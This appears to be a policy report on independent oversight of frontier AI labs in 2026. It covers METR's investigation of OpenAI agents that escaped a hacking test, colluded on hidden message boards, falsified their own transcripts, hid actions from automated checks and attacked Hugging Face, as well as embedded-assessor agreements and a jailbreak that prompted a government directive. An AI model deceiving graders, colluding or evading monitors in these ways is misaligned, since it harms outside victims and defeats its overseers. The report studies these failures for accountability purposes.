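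How much more METR learns will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories of information it may redact. In the spring, METR needed information about model architectures to rule out long hidden reasoning, and Anthropic could now redact it. Anthropic also lists computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and both are central to any estimate of how fast its research is progressing. METR has the right to call a redaction unjustified, which gives Anthropic a reason not to interpret the categories too broadly, but using that right would mean challenging a company whose cooperation METR needs.

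Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Another evaluator with the same scores could repeat METR's analysis of the benchmark trend, but would need similar access to Anthropic to repeat the rest of the November assessment.

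## Investigating an incident: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Two weeks before METR went into Anthropic in August 2026 to measure a trend, it went into OpenAI to investigate an incident. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of them escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the models had done and why.

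### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, OpenAI's agents start leaving one another notes on an improvised message board, and some reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices around 26 May. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to another such board, which agents are using during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
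| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it, makes repairs and resumes testing. |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board and attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to suspect its own models. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |
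| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports. |

Hugging Face could learn a lot from its own logs, which held more than 17,000 events. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model had attacked it or whose model it was. When it tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an openly available model instead.

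OpenAI added to its account over five weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had sought the test's solutions, but did not mention the message boards or the earlier warnings. A week later it added that the models had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. The history since May came out later, at the Black Hat security conference and in the August report. There, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

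### Six days on site

On 29 July, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how a planned two-day visit became three visits.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts, with the agents' raw reasoning, and 150,000 entries from the main message board. When the investigators asked for more, they received about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most of the entries were fragments of files. On the second visit, the investigators worked out that their transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity, a share OpenAI later put at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple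 search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent that assigned work to others. A two-day investigation would probably have missed both.

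To check that the final set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents whose transcripts they had. They concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps. A sample of 100 can't quite rule out that the agents' share was just below 95%, and the check covers only the main board.

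### What the agents did, and why

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. In each ExploitGym task, a model must exploit a program through one specified flaw, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs.

The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed, based on the ExploitGym research paper, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how that scorer worked.

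The table gives the answers to the seven questions and how well the evidence supports each.

| Question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Strong, though a few agents may have run on other models |
| What were their instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified flaw | Strong, but agents may also have treated one another's requests as instructions |
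| What did they do, in what order? | A detailed sequence for 8–13 July | Times mostly right to within minutes, occasionally hours out; only one transcript from before 6 July |
| How did they reason? | Most wanted to know about the scorer, and many knew the attack was out of bounds | Moderate, because AI agents classified the motives with little human checking |
| Did they hide their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Moderate, because the searches could have missed rare or subtle cases |
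| Did they collaborate? | Yes, with coordinators, assigned jobs and shared tools | Strong, from the messages themselves |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, mainly through its impossible tasks | Plausible, but the investigators could not rerun the model without them |

The finding about motives differs from what OpenAI said in July. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60% mainly sought information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The difference matters for prevention because locking away a test's solutions does little to stop models that are trying to defeat the scoring. The percentages are uncertain because the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

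The agents had scruples, but these rarely stopped them. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as social engineering. The third agent had itself found working login details for Hugging Face and shared them with the others. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

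### Limits of the investigation

The investigators could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible containment, but it ruled out experiments to test whether the model would do the same with solvable tasks, or something worse if given the chance. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data and had to request each dataset.

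They also had far too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When one described an agent's disguised submission of malicious code, it did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Even so, they say an investigation like this would not have been feasible in the time available without AI.

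The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them (about 7%), an agent had made the record of a command or its result differ from what happened. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but a skilful forgery would be harder to find. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

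OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private report had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried that a company might not invite outsiders in after its next incident, and that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings.

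One reader who commented on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticized OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has by law. The complaint about the terms is fair, but OpenAI handed over much more than it had first planned, including the records that exposed the falsified transcripts.

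### What METR had asked for

METR published its own proposals for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed to the narrower terms at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish what happened, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

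| METR's proposal | Practice at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest investigations, retraining without parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope |
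| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site over two and a half weeks |

OpenAI therefore came close to meeting the proposals on establishing what the agents did, but fell well short on explaining why they were disposed to do it. METR had itself suggested that narrower investigations could come first to give the public basic facts quickly, and this one provided them a little over six weeks after the attack ended.

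METR's proposals also covered how to share the findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend a detailed public report, a narrowly defined right to redact, and a statement of whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The investigators at OpenAI published a detailed report and such a statement, but OpenAI's right to redact was broad. OpenAI also published its own report, but it did not make up for what the investigators had to leave out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the investigators' report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

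### Why a test before release comes too late

OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so an ordinary pre-release test would not have covered it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Axios in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." METR did run a pre-release test on GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported on 26 June that the model cheated unusually often. That same day, agents inside OpenAI were taking control of the internal service that failed a week later. METR had found a relevant trait, but by testing one model through an API it could not learn what thousands of agents were doing on OpenAI's own network.

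Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published before the attack, gives another reason to start earlier. Apollo is concerned with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. A finished model could hide this if it acted on those goals only at well-chosen times and its reasoning was hard to read. An earlier checkpoint might be worse at hiding it or more open about it. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to act on.

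It proposes that outsiders test checkpoints during training, inspect the training data, and review the developer's decisions along the way. Reviewing those decisions could show whether a developer's repeated fixes had together created the kind of pressure on reasoning text that METR asked Anthropic about in 2025. In OpenAI's case, inspecting the training data would probably have been the most useful, because records of the May training runs would have shown agents leaving notes for one another. The research model had trained while that earlier message board was available. Only testing checkpoints might have revealed nothing unusual.

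Such work can happen during training, so it doesn't have to delay a release, but it exposes some of a company's most valuable secrets. Apollo, which hopes to do these assessments itself, suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

OpenAI's own staff saw the signs in May and June, but the tests went on. An outside assessor would need to see such signs early and also reach someone able to stop a test. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore want continuous assessment, extra investigations after serious incidents, and a route to the company's board for concerns that management does not resolve.

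### How common are such incidents?

One incident proves that an attack like this can happen. It is also some evidence of how these models behave in similar conditions, since more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. But the agents were copies of two models reading the same messages, so their behavior should count as closer to one observation than to 533.

To estimate how many incidents occur, outsiders would need to know what share of them comes to light. If that share is d and k incidents are known, the estimated total is k / d. With one known incident, the estimate would be two if half come to light, but twenty if only 5% do.

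Nobody knows d, but the way OpenAI discovered its part in this attack suggests that d could be low. The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack ended and concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. That intrusion did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. A victim with poorer security might never have noticed the attack.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents hit another company. This may be slightly overstated, since OpenAI might have disclosed the July intrusion anyway. Still, OpenAI's first statement left out the events of May and June, which had no known outside victim.

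Earlier in the year, METR had collected 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions at major developers, so misbehaviour in general is not rare. But the 44 include conduct much milder than this attack, such as faking results, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times agents ran. Searching a random sample of a company's old logs would give a better estimate, though it would miss anything the agents had hidden well. OpenAI searched its own records and by 28 July had found a few more misused accounts but nothing else on this scale. METR and Redwood could not check this, because the agreed scope of their work excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

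### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, cut the research environment's network access and required stronger isolation for each test. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family, but six days later it found another checkpoint still running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Its longer-term plan includes regular automated attacks on its own research systems, monitoring of agents' chains of thought, alignment audits and a central process for handling incidents.

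According to OpenAI, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking because they would have hidden how much the models could do. Any serious test of a dangerous ability means loosening restraints in this way, so the test environment has to be secure enough to confine the model without them. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

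The investigators' remit also did not include assessing whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR found the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents through a separate exercise, published in October.

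## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

METR and Redwood Research gained access to OpenAI in August 2026 because something had gone wrong. A month later, the heads of several leading AI companies were promising to make outside access routine. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first such agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements give the assessors far more than a connection to a finished model, but clearly less than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

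### The September pledges

Charnock and colleagues recount in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessors. He called them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

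Company leaders presented embedded assessors as the first step towards "pacing the frontier", or deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI advances. Companies that agree to slow down need to know whether their rivals have slowed down too, and assessors working inside those rivals could tell them.

"Employee-like" is imprecise, since an intern and a head of safety see very different things. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

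OpenAI had already published, on 22 September, four areas that it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for the work. One principle was that OpenAI should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if the finding is a gap in monitoring that an AI agent could exploit, but harder to justify if the finding is that the company broke a promise.

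When OpenAI announced the November agreements, it cited its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, not Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the Accord but sees them as a retreat from Altman's much stronger pledge. Mowshowitz still welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to sign anything.

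### What the four assessors will do

All four will look at alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which tests of a finished model mostly miss.

| Assessor | Main question | Access | Extent and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months; two public reports |
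| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published along the way |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | One training run in the first phase; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed only provisionally |
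| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests work? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

#### Apollo Research

Apollo is sending six people for four months. If they all work full time, they will put in nearly four times as much labour as METR did on its assessment inside Anthropic between August and October.

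They will look for what Apollo calls subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation argued that developers must be able to make four claims with confidence if they are to go on developing frontier AI safely. OpenAI's agreement, signed about six weeks later, asks Apollo to test almost exactly the same four:

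1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo had a large say in choosing the questions, even if its access is limited. It has reason to start with training, because its earlier joint work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users had asked for.

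A clean record of internal use means little unless monitors would have noticed an attempt at subversion. If a model made ten independent attempts and monitors catch half of all attempts, the chance that they miss all ten is about 0.1%. If they catch only 5%, the chance is about 60%, and the clean record is almost no evidence that the model made no attempts. Apollo therefore has to test the monitors as well as search the records.

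Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the three remaining claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction offers limited protection, because nearly everything an assessor learns inside a company is confidential and OpenAI could usually cite that instead. However, Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can check them.

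More unusually, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined and Apollo found no independent evidence, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not report what the engineer had said.

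This rule has some merit because one engineer may be wrong, and a company finds it harder to back away from a formal statement than from an informal remark. But it works worst for events that leave no record, such as a manager telling someone to ignore an alert. For these, OpenAI in effect decides whether the public hears its own employees' evidence against it.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

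The most serious complaint came less than three weeks after the announcement, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the work as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). OpenAI had said that Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources.

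If Meinke is right, the narrowing prevents Apollo from ruling out that training encouraged subversion, because that would require examining the rest of the training as well. Apollo could still find a problem, since one bad batch of data could show that training did encourage subversion. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive result.

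#### METR and Transluce

METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behaviour, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, sample checkpoints and transcripts, and design experiments to bring out bad behaviour. Choosing the run by size is a good feature of the agreement because it leaves OpenAI less room to pick one it already knows is free of such behaviour. This kind of access could have exposed the notes that agents left one another during training in May.

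Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce can run some of its own tests on the same models for comparison.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the agreement. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. The final report will list what Transluce asked for and what OpenAI refused, and explain how the refusals affected the conclusions.

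Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. An internal research model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face, and under these terms Transluce could not have published any results about that model. The complete findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's management.

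#### Goodfire

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will probably have the deepest technical access of the four, including white-box access, which outsiders seldom get.

Goodfire's agreement is also the one that least resembles an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to help the public judge whether they are safe.

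### Measured against two standards

Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, but also the chief executive of Transluce and others who assess AI for a living, so the conditions partly reflect how evaluators want companies to treat them. The table compares OpenAI's agreements with the five conditions.

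| Minimum condition | OpenAI's agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors who keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings | Transluce is unpaid and controls its text, apart from redactions and the ban on results about internal models; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Partly met |
| Several organisations with different expertise, covering a range of major risks | Four organisations, all working on alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Partly met |
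| Openness about methods, findings and terms, direct contact with the board, and narrow, time-limited redaction | Apollo and Transluce have described their terms, and Transluce can go to a board committee; OpenAI can ask for the removal of a wide range of non-public information | Partly met |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | No such protection among the terms Transluce published, though OpenAI has no fee to withhold from it | Mostly unmet |
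| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, with candid one-to-one conversations | Selected models and records, and approved contacts for Apollo | Unmet |

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its chief executive had called for the full conditions in September but accepted considerably less in November. Bargaining power probably explains this better than a change of mind, since Transluce's alternative was to go without an agreement.

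Charnock and colleagues break an embedded assessment into seven design questions. They describe several possible answers to each and recommend one. The options for publication, for example, range from keeping the whole exercise secret to publishing a detailed report.

| Design question | Recommendation | OpenAI's agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, and alignment | Alignment and monitoring, with no assessment mainly about restrictions | Partly met |
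| How do they gather information? | With the same systems, staff and documents as comparable employees, and a specific reason for any refusal | Selected access; Transluce will publish refusals | Partly met |
| How long does the work last? | Continuously | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | Unmet |
| When does it take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | In pilots that OpenAI has agreed to in advance | Unmet |
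| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all settled beforehand | Terms on access, security and conflicts of interest, but little sign of legal protection | Partly met |
| How do the findings become public? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with a narrow right to redact | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce, with a broad right to request redactions | Partly met |
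| Where can assessors take a serious concern? | To a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board, and eventually a government body | Transluce can go to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee | Mostly met |

The lack of an assessment of restrictions on internal agents is surprising. Such an assessment would cover what an agent can reach and whether it can break out, which is what went wrong in July. METR's planned work on monitoring would help OpenAI notice an escape but would do less to prevent one.

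Short assessments also miss whatever happens after they end. A company that knows when its assessors will leave can put off a risky experiment until they have gone, and even an honest company may change its monitoring the week after. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a stopgap while continuous assessment isn't feasible. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

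OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet established standards for embedded assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. She has a point, because almost no outsider had seen model checkpoints or training transcripts a year earlier. But a month before OpenAI's announcement, METR had received access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, so the lack of an industry standard did not prevent a company from offering more.

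Some of the restrictions are reasonable, because an assessor on site will come across secrets unrelated to the assessment. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, says none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR calls this a glaring omission. The messages would show what employees worry about, but presumably also product plans and private matters. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to reduce such risks without blocking all access, including supervision, limits on what assessors can take off site, and cooling-off periods before they can work elsewhere.

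### How independent are the assessors?

OpenAI chose its assessors, approved Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 for a broader assessment, which gives it a reason not to offend OpenAI. Even if both sides act in good faith, an assessor may spend less effort on a line of inquiry that it expects the company to resent. METR has admitted that its need for good relations influenced some of its choices.

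Critics also point to social ties. AI safety is a small field, and people who assess a company may have worked with its staff or may hope to. Apollo's earlier joint research with OpenAI gave it useful knowledge for the new assessment, but also a relationship to protect. Such ties are a reason to ask for an assessor's evidence, though they don't prove its findings wrong. Redaction makes the problem worse because readers see less of that evidence.

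Small staffs are a more practical weakness. In METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March, one person tested some of the company's monitoring systems for three weeks. That person found several previously unknown weaknesses, but even Apollo's six people could read only a tiny fraction of a large training run unless AI did most of the reading.

Defenders of the assessors can fairly point out that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, only computing power, equipment and desks, and that METR follows a similar policy. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined because it believed it could do more good by itself. That refusal suggests that pleasing OpenAI is not Goodfire's main aim, although a company that OpenAI once considered buying is still an odd choice of independent assessor.

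The best evidence of assessors' independence is that they have published things companies would rather they hadn't. METR reported in November that Anthropic had publicly understated its own acceleration, and NPR credits such work with raising public awareness of the risks. Meinke's complaint about OpenAI is another impressive example because Apollo made it while its staff still depended on the company for access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits in public an essential part of the agreement, and that right has evidently been useful.

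These examples show that an assessor can embarrass a company and keep working, at least for a while. But readers see only the criticism that assessors publish, so they can't tell how much assessors leave out or how often they decide not to embarrass a company.

### The dismissed researchers

Outside assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk, and OpenAI's staff had a new reason to be cautious. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

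A week later the dismissed researchers published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had until then been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). They also accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

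Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI holds the evidence and both the company and the researchers have an interest in the answer. A company may legitimately dismiss people who leak its secrets, and a promise to let assessors in does not entitle every employee to decide what those assessors see. Whoever is right, other employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably tell assessors less than the rules allow.

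A list of approved contacts offers some protection to the people on it, since OpenAI could hardly treat a conversation it had approved in advance as a leak. But an engineer with a worry that management doesn't share may well not be on the list, and Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that engineer. Von Arx argues that employees are valuable to assessors because they point out what the assessors have missed, and this arrangement will tend to filter out the information assessors least expect.

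### Bank examiners

Anthropic has compared embedded assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, and Charnock and colleagues add nuclear power, meat production and drug manufacturing to the list of industries with on-site inspection. An embedded assessor's daily work may be quite similar to that of a bank examiner, who reads internal records, questions staff and tries to work out whether the bank is as sound as its managers believe.

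American bank examiners have legal powers that OpenAI's assessors lack. They can look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The bank doesn't choose them and can't end their work after six weeks. At OpenAI, Transluce has to ask for further records, and Apollo has to involve the company before a serious conversation with an employee who isn't on the list. A bank's supervisor can also order it to stop taking dangerous risks. Apollo could tell OpenAI and, subject to redaction, the public if it found that a model was undermining the controls on it, but OpenAI would decide what to do about it.

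Apollo and Transluce have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they will publish their reports. Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so depositors seldom learn what they found. But a bank supervisor can act on its findings without publishing them. The assessors at OpenAI can only publicise their findings or appeal to the board, so redaction weakens them more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

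## What governments can demand to see

Bank examiners get their powers from statutes. Governments could pass similar laws for AI, and a few have started to. In 2026, however, the US federal government relied mainly on inviting developers to cooperate and on its treatment of Anthropic, which served as a warning to other developers. It gained early access to some of the most capable models, under rules the public could not read.

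### The June order

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, about two months after Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability alarmed officials. The order sets up a voluntary arrangement that, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, closely mirrors a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025.

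The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs security agencies and the Treasury to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" chosen jointly with the government. The aim is to let organisations such as critical infrastructure operators fix their software before attackers get similar tools.

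The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as many news reports said, so the government may have a model for considerably longer than that before the public does. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's code of practice and twice what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can offer less.

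The order states that it does not impose mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed authority from an existing statute, or a new one from Congress, to impose licensing lawfully.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later, the administration used an existing power that could take a model off the market. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

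Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The concern turned out to come from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

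Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If these results are right, the withdrawal was probably a false alarm.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though, and outsiders have heard mostly its side. Anthropic's comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried that the same technique would work on harder targets, where Fable 5 could do things that Haiku 4.5 can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities.

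Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

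Export controls gave the government bargaining power, though no right to inspect anything. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, computing power, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It described these promises as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, so the government might have got some of these things without the controls.

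OpenAI seems to have taken notice. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but its argument here is fairly convincing, since a developer that had watched Anthropic lose its two best models overnight could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional. The paper also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But a real licensing law would normally require the government to give its reasons, which outsiders could then have examined.

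### What the public could find out

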